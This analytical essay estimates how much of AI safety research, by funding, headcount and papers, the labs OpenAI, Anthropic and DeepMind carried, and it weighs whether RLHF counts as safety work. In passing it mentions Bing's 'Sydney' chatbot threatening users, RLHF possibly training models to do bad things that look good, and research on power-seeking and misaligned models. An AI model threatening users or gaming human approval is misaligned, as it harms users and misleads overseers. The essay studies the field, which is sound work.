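The donations stayed with the nonprofit when the researchers moved to the company. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it finished the year with net assets of $30.8 million. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023) reports that the nonprofit kept control of all its financial assets and spent none of them on setting up the company. If Open Philanthropy paid its third $10 million on schedule, the money went to an organisation that spent only a tenth of what it received that year. The board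 seat was still valuable, though, because the nonprofit's board still controlled the company.

The payroll changed gradually. In 2019 the nonprofit paid Chris Olah $286,000 and related organisations paid him $133,000, according to ProPublica. By 2020 the nonprofit had only 11 employees, and it attributed its research achievements that year, including GPT-3, to its control of OpenAI LP, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. OpenAI released its first product that year and did not yet have much income from customers, so the team that taught a model to summarise Reddit posts was working mainly on investors' money.

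### Anthropic's first shareholders

Anthropic was never a charity. In 2021 it announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn (Anthropic 2021). The other named investors were Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures). Anthropic planned to spend the money on computing-heavy research into making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. Amodei, its chief executive, expected to concentrate on research at first, so the investment looked much like funding for a research institute.

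A second round in 2022 raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried led it, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, according to the entry on Anthropic at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The two rounds raised $704 million in total, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had granted to AI safety by 2023.

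Many of these people also funded the field as philanthropists, Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. By one estimate, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million in grants to AI safety projects in 2022. A record of grants would include that $32 million but not the $580 million.

There are good reasons not to count investment in a lab as philanthropy. A donor gives money away for a purpose and has no claim on it afterwards. An investor gets part of the company in return and can sell it later, possibly at a profit. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its Anthropic shares were still worth something to its creditors. An investor also accepts that the company may spend the money on whatever its managers think best, including training more capable models to sell.

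But some investments are partly gifts. If an investor pays more for shares than they would be worth to someone interested only in profit, the extra money is a gift to the company. For example, if Tallinn had paid $10 million for shares worth $7 million to an ordinary investor, he would in effect have donated $3 million.

The size of this gift is very hard to estimate for Anthropic. The company had no product, and its investors may have accepted a worse deal than they would have elsewhere because they wanted a safety-minded lab to exist. They may equally have thought they were getting a bargain. Anthropic's later success in raising billions of dollars doesn't settle the question, because *V* depends on what a careful buyer would have paid in 2021. Still, unless the gift was most of the price, it makes sense to count the money as the company's own.

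### Grants made by labs

Labs have also paid for research by outsiders, though mostly after the main period. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants for university groups, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. The topics included interpretability, supervising tasks that people can't judge unaided, and weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker model's judgements to train a stronger one). Together, these grants and the Frontier Model Forum's similarly sized AI Safety Fund came to less than Open Philanthropy's one grant to OpenAI.

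As of the end of 2025, OpenAI's largest round of giving had little to do with alignment. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations for purposes such as teaching people about AI and supporting veterans' mental health. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) calls this OpenAI's largest philanthropic commitment to outside groups to that point, so none of its grant programmes for alignment research can have been as large.

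That could change. OpenAI's *Our structure* values the foundation's 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion. McKay's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* reports that the foundation has earmarked $25 billion for medical breakthroughs and what the foundation calls "AI resilience". If 1% of that went to alignment research, alignment would get $250 million, about three quarters of everything Open Philanthropy had granted to AI safety by 2023. But resilience here means practical infrastructure, and it may include very little alignment research.

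### Sorting the papers by payer

Of the 99 names from the three labs on the nine papers counted in the previous section, 53 belonged to people at Anthropic, 29 to people at OpenAI after it had taken on investors, and eight to people at DeepMind. Only nine belonged to OpenAI staff in its years as a charity. This rough count suggests that commercial money paid for about 90% of the labs' work on these papers.

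Judging by author counts, donors supported about half of the two labs' contribution to the early papers, which later papers mostly built on. The five papers from 2016 to 2018 list nine names from OpenAI, which was then funded by donations, and eight from DeepMind, which was owned by Google. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 RLHF paper, was written by OpenAI researchers paid from donations and DeepMind researchers paid by Google.

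DeepMind paid for its safety team throughout, and Anthropic has done so since its founding in 2021, if money from philanthropists who bought shares counts as company money. OpenAI paid for its own team from 2020 onwards, only partly in 2019, and not before that. Grant records are still a poor guide to OpenAI's early funding, because Musk, Hoffman and Newell were giving to an AI developer. A total of grants from AI safety funders would include Open Philanthropy's $30 million but miss most of the other donations.

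## How large a part of the field worked inside the labs?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic probably employed about a fifth of all technical AI safety researchers in 2022, and perhaps a third of those doing prosaic work. Technical research covers AI systems and the theory behind them, but not policy or governance. Labs do not publish the size of their safety teams, so these figures come from outsiders who searched staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and author lists, and guessed when the information was incomplete.

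Sebastian Farquhar made an early estimate in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Stephen McAleese went through the field organisation by organisation in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In between, he estimated what companies spent on safety research. A dataset of conference papers from 2026 makes it possible to count publications as well as people.

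| Measure | Labs | Whole field | Labs' share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar: technical researchers, end of 2016 | 4–7 | about 30 | 13–23% | Conversations with researchers; the total comes from a separate estimate for 2017 |
| McAleese: technical researchers, 2022 | 55 | 277 | 20% | Staff pages, questions to staff, author counts, LinkedIn |
| McAleese: spending, 2023 | $32 million | $112 million | 29% | Team size × salary × 2 for companies, plus grants from the three largest philanthropic funders |
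| McAleese: technical researchers, 2025 | 90 | 604 | 15% | Staff pages, LinkedIn and research output, then a guess |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | up to 232 | about 2,300 | up to 10% | A language model sorts the papers and checks affiliations |

### From a handful of people to a fifth of the field

In 2014 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the explicit work on AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million. By the end of 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and total spending had reached about $6.6 million. Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI, 3 to 4 full-time equivalents at DeepMind, and 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. If the last range applies to each company, the labs had the equivalent of four to seven full-time people on safety, about as many as MIRI. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the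 careers charity 80,000 Hours, later estimated that the whole technical field had about 30 people in 2017.

Farquhar assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Four to seven of them would have cost $1.2 million to $2.1 million, or 18% to 32% of the field's $6.6 million in spending. That range is too high for 2016, because most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived at the very end of the year. But the $6.6 million also covered strategy and outreach, so the labs' share of technical spending alone would have been larger.

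Farquhar warned that measuring by spending could exaggerate the labs' growth. In his figures, a lightly funded nonprofit researcher who moved to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much without necessarily getting more done. The difference between OpenAI and MIRI was much smaller, because MIRI's budget came to $250,000 per research fellow.

With so few people, a single project could take up much of the labs' safety staff. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 RLHF paper, had six authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. It came out only six months after the date of Farquhar's count.

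Evidence for the next few years is thinner. One estimate put the number of full-time technical safety researchers worldwide at about 50 in 2020. A bibliography of safety research from 2016 to 2020 lists two labs, DeepMind and OpenAI, and two university groups, the Berkeley centre and the Future of Humanity Institute, as the largest contributors of technical papers, though it was meant to be complete only for organisations with an explicit interest in safety.

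McAleese compiled a proper list for 2022, counting people who worked full-time to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He read staff pages or asked employees where he could. He also counted the people who wrote DeepMind publications tagged as safety, and did the same for OpenAI publications that he judged to be about safety.

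McAleese put the number of researchers at 20 for DeepMind, 20 for OpenAI and 15 for Anthropic. The Berkeley centre had 25, more than any single lab, while Redwood had 12 and MIRI 10. The largest entry was "Other", with 80 people. It covered everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, in the previous six months but worked at none of the listed organisations, including independent researchers, graduate students and people on training programmes.

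McAleese gave ranges of 5 to 60 for DeepMind, 5 to 50 for OpenAI and 5 to 40 for Anthropic. If every other entry is right, the labs' share is 6% with all three at the bottom of their ranges and 40% with all three at the top. Neither extreme is likely, since he would have to be badly wrong about all three companies in the same direction.

Papers from that year suggest his counts of the labs' safety staff were somewhat low. The paper by Bai and colleagues has 31 authors, twice his figure for Anthropic's entire safety staff, and InstructGPT's 20 authors would account for everyone he counted at OpenAI. Many of these authors probably spent most of their time building models and would not have called themselves safety researchers. Even counting all 31 at Anthropic would raise the labs' share of the field only from 20% to 24%.

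By 2025 McAleese counted 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, out of 604 at 67 active organisations. Since his first count, the number at the labs had grown by about two thirds, and the number elsewhere had more than doubled. Part of the growth elsewhere was real, since it came from four organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later: the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff; METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, with 50 between them; and the interpretability company Goodfire, with 29. The rest may be because he found more organisations to list.

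McAleese's graph of earlier years can't be used to trace how the labs' share changed, because he assumes that each organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. McAleese agreed when a reader objected that the total for 2015 was too high.

Other readers thought the lab figures for 2025 were too low. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, and another put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had worked from research agendas and published output, counting only teams that did safety or interpretability full-time. He accepted that he might have missed people at fast-growing companies, and that staff who work on safety only some of the time could add up to a lot. Ten more people at Google DeepMind would raise the labs' share only from 15% to 16%, but a large number of uncounted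 staff working on safety part of the time would raise it substantially.

But McAleese undercounted researchers outside the labs too. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many university researchers work on safety, some of them full-time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If the missing people are mostly academics, the labs' true share is below 15%.

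### The share of prosaic work

Removing agent foundations hardly changes these results, because so few people worked on it. MIRI had only 10 of the 277 researchers in 2022. Entries that mix many kinds of research are a larger difficulty. The table below shows the results after removing agent foundations, then the mixed entries, then a few groups that clearly did something else.

| Step | 2022 | 2025 |
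|---|---|---|
| All technical researchers | 277 | 604 |
| Less agent foundations | −10 | −8 |
| Less entries too mixed to classify | −94 | −78 |
| Less other kinds of research | −5 | −34 |
| Roughly prosaic | 168 | 484 |
| Of whom at labs | 55 | 90 |
| Labs' share | 33% | 19% |

The mixed entries for 2022 are "Other", the Future of Humanity Institute and Apart Research, which organises research sprints. For 2025 they are Apart and three organisations that train or house researchers with many different interests. Other kinds of research include multi-agent theory, forecasting and interdisciplinary work. The Alignment Research Center stays in the count because its theory is about systems trained with machine learning, and it has too few staff for moving it to make a difference.

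This procedure probably overstates the labs' share, since it counts everyone on their safety teams as doing prosaic work and excludes 80 unaffiliated people, many of whom were doing it too. If all 80 were, the labs' share in 2022 would fall to 22%. Using Bai and colleagues' 31 authors for Anthropic would instead raise it to 39%. A quarter to two fifths is a reasonable range for the last year of the main period.

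To have had half of all prosaic researchers in 2022, labs would have needed about 113, twice as many as McAleese estimated they had. His upper limits allow for that many. But a count that generous would put the labs at half only if it applied to labs alone, because a looser definition of safety research would also include a great many academics working on robustness and transparency.

The labs' 2025 share depends even more on definitions. If testing models for dangerous abilities doesn't count as alignment, METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute are also excluded, and the labs' share rises from 19% to 23%.

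A newer count of lab staff gives much higher numbers. In early 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs how many of their people worked on safety, and they declined to answer. She then commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searches public profiles and websites. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which reprinted her column, Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119, three times McAleese's figure.

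If these 373 people replace the lab staff in the 2025 calculation, labs have 49% of the prosaic total. But this comparison understates the outsiders' share. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure or protect users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs for a reward, while McAleese used a much narrower definition for universities and nonprofits. The outside field had also kept growing, and one survey of talent programmes put the number of people who would finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500.

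The labs complained that Glass.ai's figures were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of staff whose job was reducing risks from advanced AI. It did not provide a better number. A company has an interest in a broad definition of safety work, but the claim has some merit, since the people who train a model also largely determine how it behaves.

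Arb Research took that broader view in 2025, when it estimated that more than 500 FTE worked on iterative alignment, most of them on the teams that adjust models after their main training. With 500 people in place of McAleese's 90, labs would have 56% of prosaic researchers. Counting nearly everyone who makes a chatbot follow instructions is the easiest way to get a majority. Christiano's definition arguably allows it, but a funder asking who is working on the alignment of much more capable systems would leave most of these people out.

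### What the labs spent

McAleese's spending estimate for 2023 covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a start-up with a safety team. He asked what it would cost to run the same teams as nonprofits, and calculated

annual cost = number of safety researchers × average salary × 2.

The result was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. If the four companies still employed the 65 safety researchers he had counted in 2022, that is about $490,000 per researcher.

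The factor of two covers payroll taxes, health insurance, offices, travel, computing and a researcher's other expenses. McAleese based it on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood's were 3.3 times. The gap would make sense if MIRI's mathematicians needed little besides a salary while Redwood's experimenters also needed computing and contractors. A lab's safety team resembles Redwood much more than MIRI. Replacing the factor of two with Redwood's ratio raises the labs' total from $32 million to $53 million, while using MIRI's lowers it to $26 million.

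Even Redwood's ratio may be too low for a lab, because labs experiment on larger models. McAleese called his estimate conservative because he expected companies such as OpenAI to spend much more on computing than nonprofits did. According to Mint, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new team for aligning superintelligent systems in 2023, but dissolved the team within a year. If the team had ever used close to that share, salaries would probably have been a minor part of its costs.

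There is also no agreed way to divide the cost of a model between safety research and the company's other work. Suppose a safety team experiments on a model that the company has already trained for its customers. The training may have cost tens of millions of dollars. Counting none of that as safety spending makes the labs' contribution look small, but counting all of it would be absurd, because the company would have spent the money anyway. An outside team, however, would have had to raise the full amount to get the same model.

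The three largest philanthropic funders gave about $80 million for AI safety in 2023: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Some of this may be double counted, because Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year. Using McAleese's central estimate of company spending, the companies accounted for 29% of the combined total, and his range puts their share between 19% and 40%. To match the philanthropists, the companies would have had to spend five times their safety researchers' salaries. That ratio is far higher than either nonprofit's, but quite possible for a team that trains large models.

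Grants also pay for policy work, training programmes and conferences, so the companies' share of technical research spending was higher than their share of the combined total. Counting government and university spending lowers the companies' share. McAleese put that spending at about $11 million in 2023, most of it from a US National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy partly funded. His estimate for universities was deliberately cautious, at $1 million. His upper bound of $64 million would reduce the companies' share to 18%.

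Headcounts are a better guide than dollars to the labs' share of the field. An estimate of the number of people at a lab may be off by a factor of two, but an estimate of their computing costs could be off by much more, and those costs depend partly on accounting choices that more information wouldn't settle.

### What conference papers add

Counting publications avoids having to decide who works on safety full-time. In 2026 researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The AI safety class, which covered risks from advanced or misaligned systems, had 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. This class was fairly narrow, because work on truthfulness and reliability, on ethics and fairness, and on general capabilities went into the other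 three.

The researchers then searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of known safety organisations and funders, and used a language model to classify each match as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Google DeepMind's staff appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. The three labs therefore had staff on at most 232 papers, or about 10%, since some papers may have had authors from two labs. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about half the labs' combined figure and at least ten times as many as for any other philanthropic funder.

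Labs led an even smaller share. Google DeepMind was the main organisation behind 42 of its 107 papers. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48. Mila was credited with 46, though the researchers acknowledge that these include some papers on which its members were only co-authors or mentors.

Nearly three quarters of the papers had no connection to any organisation or funder on the list. This supports the academic's complaint about McAleese's headcount, that a great deal of safety research comes from people whom nobody in the AI safety community would think to count. The search covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements, so it will have missed some connections, but it would have to have missed a great many to change this conclusion.

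Restricting the count to prosaic work makes almost no difference, because nearly all the papers in the dataset were prosaic. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Agent foundations had 27, since most research on that topic appears outside machine-learning conferences.

The main problem for this history is that most of the safety papers are too recent. Only 114 date from 2019 to 2022, and over 90% come from 2024 or later, when the subject had become popular in universities. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Labs may therefore have accounted for well over 10% of the papers in the main period, but there are too few papers from those years to give a reliable figure.

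Counting conference papers also leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. Each paper counts once, whether it took two students a summer or 31 people most of a year. Both problems make the labs' share of the effort look smaller than it is, so 10% is best read as a low estimate.

The labs' part of the field looks much larger when measured by citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six leading American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Anthropic and OpenAI publish little. After an adjustment for shared authorship, they had 62 and 64 papers respectively on any generative AI topic, compared with Google DeepMind's 969.

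Labs supplied 93% of the names on the best-known prosaic alignment papers while employing perhaps a third of the researchers. Other researchers read and build on a lab paper far more often than a typical university paper, which helps explain the difference.

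## How far do grant shares misstate what the field worked on?

McAleese's central estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* implies that labs paid for 29% of the combined AI safety spending by labs and the three largest philanthropic funders in 2023. An estimate of the prosaic share based only on the funders' grants could therefore be off by at most 29 percentage points, and the error is probably much smaller.

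To see why, write *G* and *B* again for grants and the labs' own spending, and *g* and *b* for the prosaic fraction of each. The prosaic share of all this money is

(*gG* + *bB*) / (*G* + *B*).

The grant share *g* equals (*gG* + *gB*) / (*G* + *B*). Subtracting it from the line above removes *gG* and leaves the error:

(*b* − *g*) × *B* / (*G* + *B*).

Since *b* − *g* can't be more than 1, the error can't exceed *B* / (*G* + *B*), the labs' share of total spending. It would reach that limit only if grants paid for no prosaic work and labs paid only for prosaic work.

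### What the 2023 figures give

In 2023 *G* was about $80 million, and McAleese's central figure for *B* was $32 million. We can treat *b* as 1, because almost all the safety research labs publish is about machine-learning systems, and assume for illustration that 40% of grant money went to prosaic work. Grants then paid for $32 million of prosaic research and labs for another $32 million. Prosaic work's share of all funding was therefore $64 million out of $112 million, or 57%, so the 40% grant share is 17 points too low.

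The table repeats the calculation for both ends of McAleese's range.

| Labs' spending | Labs' share of the total | Grant share (assumed) | Prosaic share of all spending | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 million | 19% | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| $32 million | 29% | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| $54 million | 40% | 40% | 64% | 24 points |

On these assumptions, prosaic work gets most of the money once labs spend more than $16 million, which is below even McAleese's lower limit. A person reading only the grant record would therefore wrongly conclude that most of the money went to other things. But this depends heavily on the assumption that 40% of grant money went to prosaic work. If 80% had, $32 million of lab spending would have raised prosaic work's share by less than 6 points.

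Uncertainty about *G* matters much less. Removing the $3.1 million that may be counted under both Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund changes the error by about half a point. The total was also stable from year to year. According to McAleese's later update, the same three funders gave $80.8 million in 2024. However, Open Philanthropy's giving rose from $46 million to $63.6 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fell from $30 million to $13.2 million.

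A more serious objection is that the $80 million also paid for policy research, conferences and training, while the lab figure covers only technical research. Excluding those grants shrinks the error by raising the prosaic share of the remaining grants, but enlarges it by giving the labs more weight. If the excluded grants totaled $20 million, grants for technical research would be $60 million, 53% of it prosaic, and the prosaic share of all technical spending would be 70%. The error would be 16 percentage points instead of 17.

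### Counting people instead of money

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* acknowledged in 2017 that other measures, such as what people in the field were working on, might matter more than funding. The formula also works with headcounts, if *B* is the number of researchers at labs and *G* is the number elsewhere. McAleese counted 55 lab researchers and 222 others in 2022, which gives labs a weight of 20% and raises the assumed 40% to 52%. His 2025 count, with 90 lab researchers out of 604, raises it to 49%.

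Money gives the labs more weight because they spend more on each researcher. If a lab researcher costs *k* times as much as one elsewhere, the 2022 headcount implies that labs' share of spending is

55*k* / (55*k* + 222).

Labs' share of spending is 20% if lab researchers cost the same as other researchers, about 28% if they cost 60% more and 33% if they cost twice as much. McAleese's estimates of people and money therefore roughly agree if lab researchers cost about 60% more, though the two estimates are a year apart.

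Some of the extra cost of prosaic research buys computing, which makes more research possible. The rest goes to higher pay for the same work, which raises the prosaic share of spending without changing what the field does. Headcount is therefore a better measure than spending of what the field worked on.

The headcounts also suggest that 40% is too low for researchers outside the labs. Of the 222 in 2022, 113 belonged to groups doing roughly prosaic research, and another 94 were in entries too mixed to classify. The prosaic share of outside researchers was therefore between 51%, if none of those 94 did prosaic work, and 93%, if all of them did. Adding the labs raises those figures to 61% and 95%, so leaving out the labs' researchers would understate the share by between 1 and 10 points.

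By 2022 the people outside the labs were mostly doing the same broad kind of research as the people inside, which makes a very large error in the field allocation unlikely. It doesn't show that most grant money went to prosaic work, since universities paid some of the people outside the labs and grants paid for many things besides researchers.

### Which grants count as prosaic?

Calculating *g* means sorting grants by the research they paid for, but the largest grants often didn't specify any. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million, both as general support over three years. MIRI expected to spend most of its grant on the salaries of researchers, research engineers and support staff. OpenAI's grant was eight times as large, so *g* for 2017 depends almost entirely on how one classifies that grant.

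There are two obvious rules for classifying a grant as prosaic. A purpose rule counts a grant only if the money is specifically for research on machine-learning systems. A recipient rule counts the whole grant if the people it supports work mainly on such systems.

Both rules classify some grants the same way. Open Philanthropy gave the Montreal institute Mila $2.4 million over four years for technical safety research, with $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and the rest for two professors at McGill University (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Berkeley received $1.1 million in 2019, which let Jacob Steinhardt pay students to work on robustness and on learning people's values (Longterm Wiki, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*).

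Other grants are hard to classify. In 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps research groups, received $403,890 to hire contractors and part-time staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It had previously helped the centre with its website and events. This grant counts under the recipient rule but not the purpose rule.

The table applies both rules to ten of the 2017 grants. Most of the entries come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation.

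| Grant | Amount | Record | Prosaic by purpose? | Prosaic by recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general support | $30,000,000 | Open Philanthropy | No | Yes |
| MIRI, general support | $3,750,000 | Open Philanthropy | No | No |
| Mila, AI safety research | $2,400,000 | Good Ventures | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Humanity Institute, general support | $1,995,425 | Good Ventures | No | No |
| UCLA School of Law, AI governance | $1,536,222 | Good Ventures | No | No |
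| Stanford, support for the computer scientist Percy Liang | $1,337,600 | Good Ventures | Yes | Yes |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, help for the Berkeley centre | $403,890 | Good Ventures | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, general support | $100,000 | Good Ventures | No | No |
| Stanford, planning grant for Liang | $25,000 | Good Ventures | Yes | Yes |
| Distill Prize, for clear explanations of machine learning | $25,000 | Good Ventures | No | Yes |
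| **Prosaic share of $41.6 million** | | | **9%** | **82%** |

Without the OpenAI grant, the purpose rule gives 33% and the recipient rule 36%. Nearly all of the 73-point difference between 9% and 82% therefore comes from one decision about that grant. By comparison, the lowest and highest estimates of the prosaic share in the 2023 example differ by 12 points.

Neither rule describes the OpenAI grant well. The purpose rule counts none of the money as prosaic research, although OpenAI's safety team was doing almost nothing else. The recipient rule counts all of it as alignment spending, although most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. It would be more accurate to count only the part that paid for safety research and leave the rest out of the total. If that part was a tenth, or $3 million, the prosaic share of the ten grants under the recipient rule is 49%. The tenth is a guess,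 because OpenAI did not publish a budget for its safety team.

Governance grants cause a similar problem. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant the funder made at least partly for its effect on governance. A grant on that list could also have had a technical purpose, so anyone calculating shares has to split it between headings or put all of it under one.

Counting grants over more years makes the shares depend less on how any one grant is classified. The OpenAI grant was 9% of the roughly $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023, on McAleese's count, so reclassifying it changes the cumulative share by 9 points instead of 73. Large grants still matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but its mean was $1.67 million because a few grants were very large. Its $11 million for the Berkeley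 centre in 2021 is also hard to classify, since the centre did both mathematical theory and experiments with learning systems.

### What the labs published

The other fraction in the formula, *b*, is much easier to estimate. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collects the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 80 in total, and assigns each to the approach that fits it best. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked at one of the companies, provided they could help developers build AI that was unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

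| Approach | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, including judgements that are hard to make |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Work out what a trained model computes |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Test models for dangerous abilities |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power |
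| Honest AI | 3 | Stop models misleading people |
| Safety by design | 2 | Find safer alternatives to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems |
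| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do |

Agent foundations belongs under safety by design, along with other proposals for replacing deep learning. Even if neither of the two papers in that category were about prosaic alignment, 78 of the 80 papers would be. By this count *b* is at least 97%, and using 97% instead of 100% in the 2023 example lowers the prosaic share by less than a percentage point.

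The zeros in the table are less reliable. DeepMind has a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and its researchers helped create Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems. Delaney and colleagues missed this work because the papers had first authors from elsewhere, were not on DeepMind's website or did not have the search terms in their titles. Their dataset also counts a large engineering project and a short theoretical paper equally, so the 39% of papers on human feedback could represent well over 39% of the cost.

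The share of a lab's publications that are about safety is a poor guide to how much of its budget goes to safety, because labs don't publish most of their research on improving language models. A lab that published all its safety work and nothing else would score 100% even if safety were a tiny part of what it did. DeepMind's share is also lower because it publishes so much on applications of AI to science. Counts from company websites have gaps too, and one that showed a falling share of safety posts at Anthropic appears to have left out the separate site where Anthropic puts much of its alignment research.

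### Was RLHF safety research or product development?

Human feedback was the largest approach in the labs' published safety research, and also the one people most dispute counting as safety spending. Delaney and colleagues note that RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes AI systems more useful, and that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. They expected companies to prefer methods that bring benefits quickly, such as RLHF, over debate and other approaches that might take years.

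In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. When he started, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. Debate and amplification also need such judgements, so he thought researchers had to make the simpler method, RLHF, work before they could attempt them. He accepted that RLHF might teach a model to do bad things that look good to people, but he thought researchers would learn more about such failures from a working system than from arguing about a hypothetical one.

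His account of the project also shows why its costs are hard to classify. Irving's team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members then started putting it into products, which became the work of a separate team under Ryan Lowe. The same people used the same method throughout, so it is unclear when their salaries stopped being safety spending.

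The critics' main complaint was that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. One commenter argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. More than a year passed between the two releases, and in that time the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The commenter took this as a sign that companies would not have developed RLHF anyway.

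Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use, and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had almost the same effect. Two models that OpenAI released in 2022 offer some evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on responses that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement, while another commenter found ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model or its data.

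The first commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its alter ego "Sydney" and for threatening users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the best alternative to RLHF. If that guess is right, the alternative made a product with little commercial future, which would be good evidence for RLHF's importance.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about ChatGPT's effect than it first appeared. The commenter was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT could have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. He guessed that the effect of his own work at OpenAI was a few days.

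Another critic argued that RLHF research could not have helped. In the critic's view, safety researchers had achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF without any concern for safety, and had done harm by improving AI's capabilities if companies would not have. Christiano replied that doing useful work sooner is most of what any scientist achieves, and that the harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

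RLHF can count as safety spending even if it did more harm than good, since safety research can fail or backfire. A commenter under *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* suspects that labs pay for interpretability and similar work because AI needs some steering to be useful. Even if so, that research would still be part of what the field worked on.

What companies would have done anyway affects the accounts. Christiano's argument that RLHF did little harm relies partly on the claim that somebody would have developed it for commercial reasons sooner or later. If so, OpenAI would eventually have paid for it as product development, and it is misleading to count the whole cost as safety spending in *B*.

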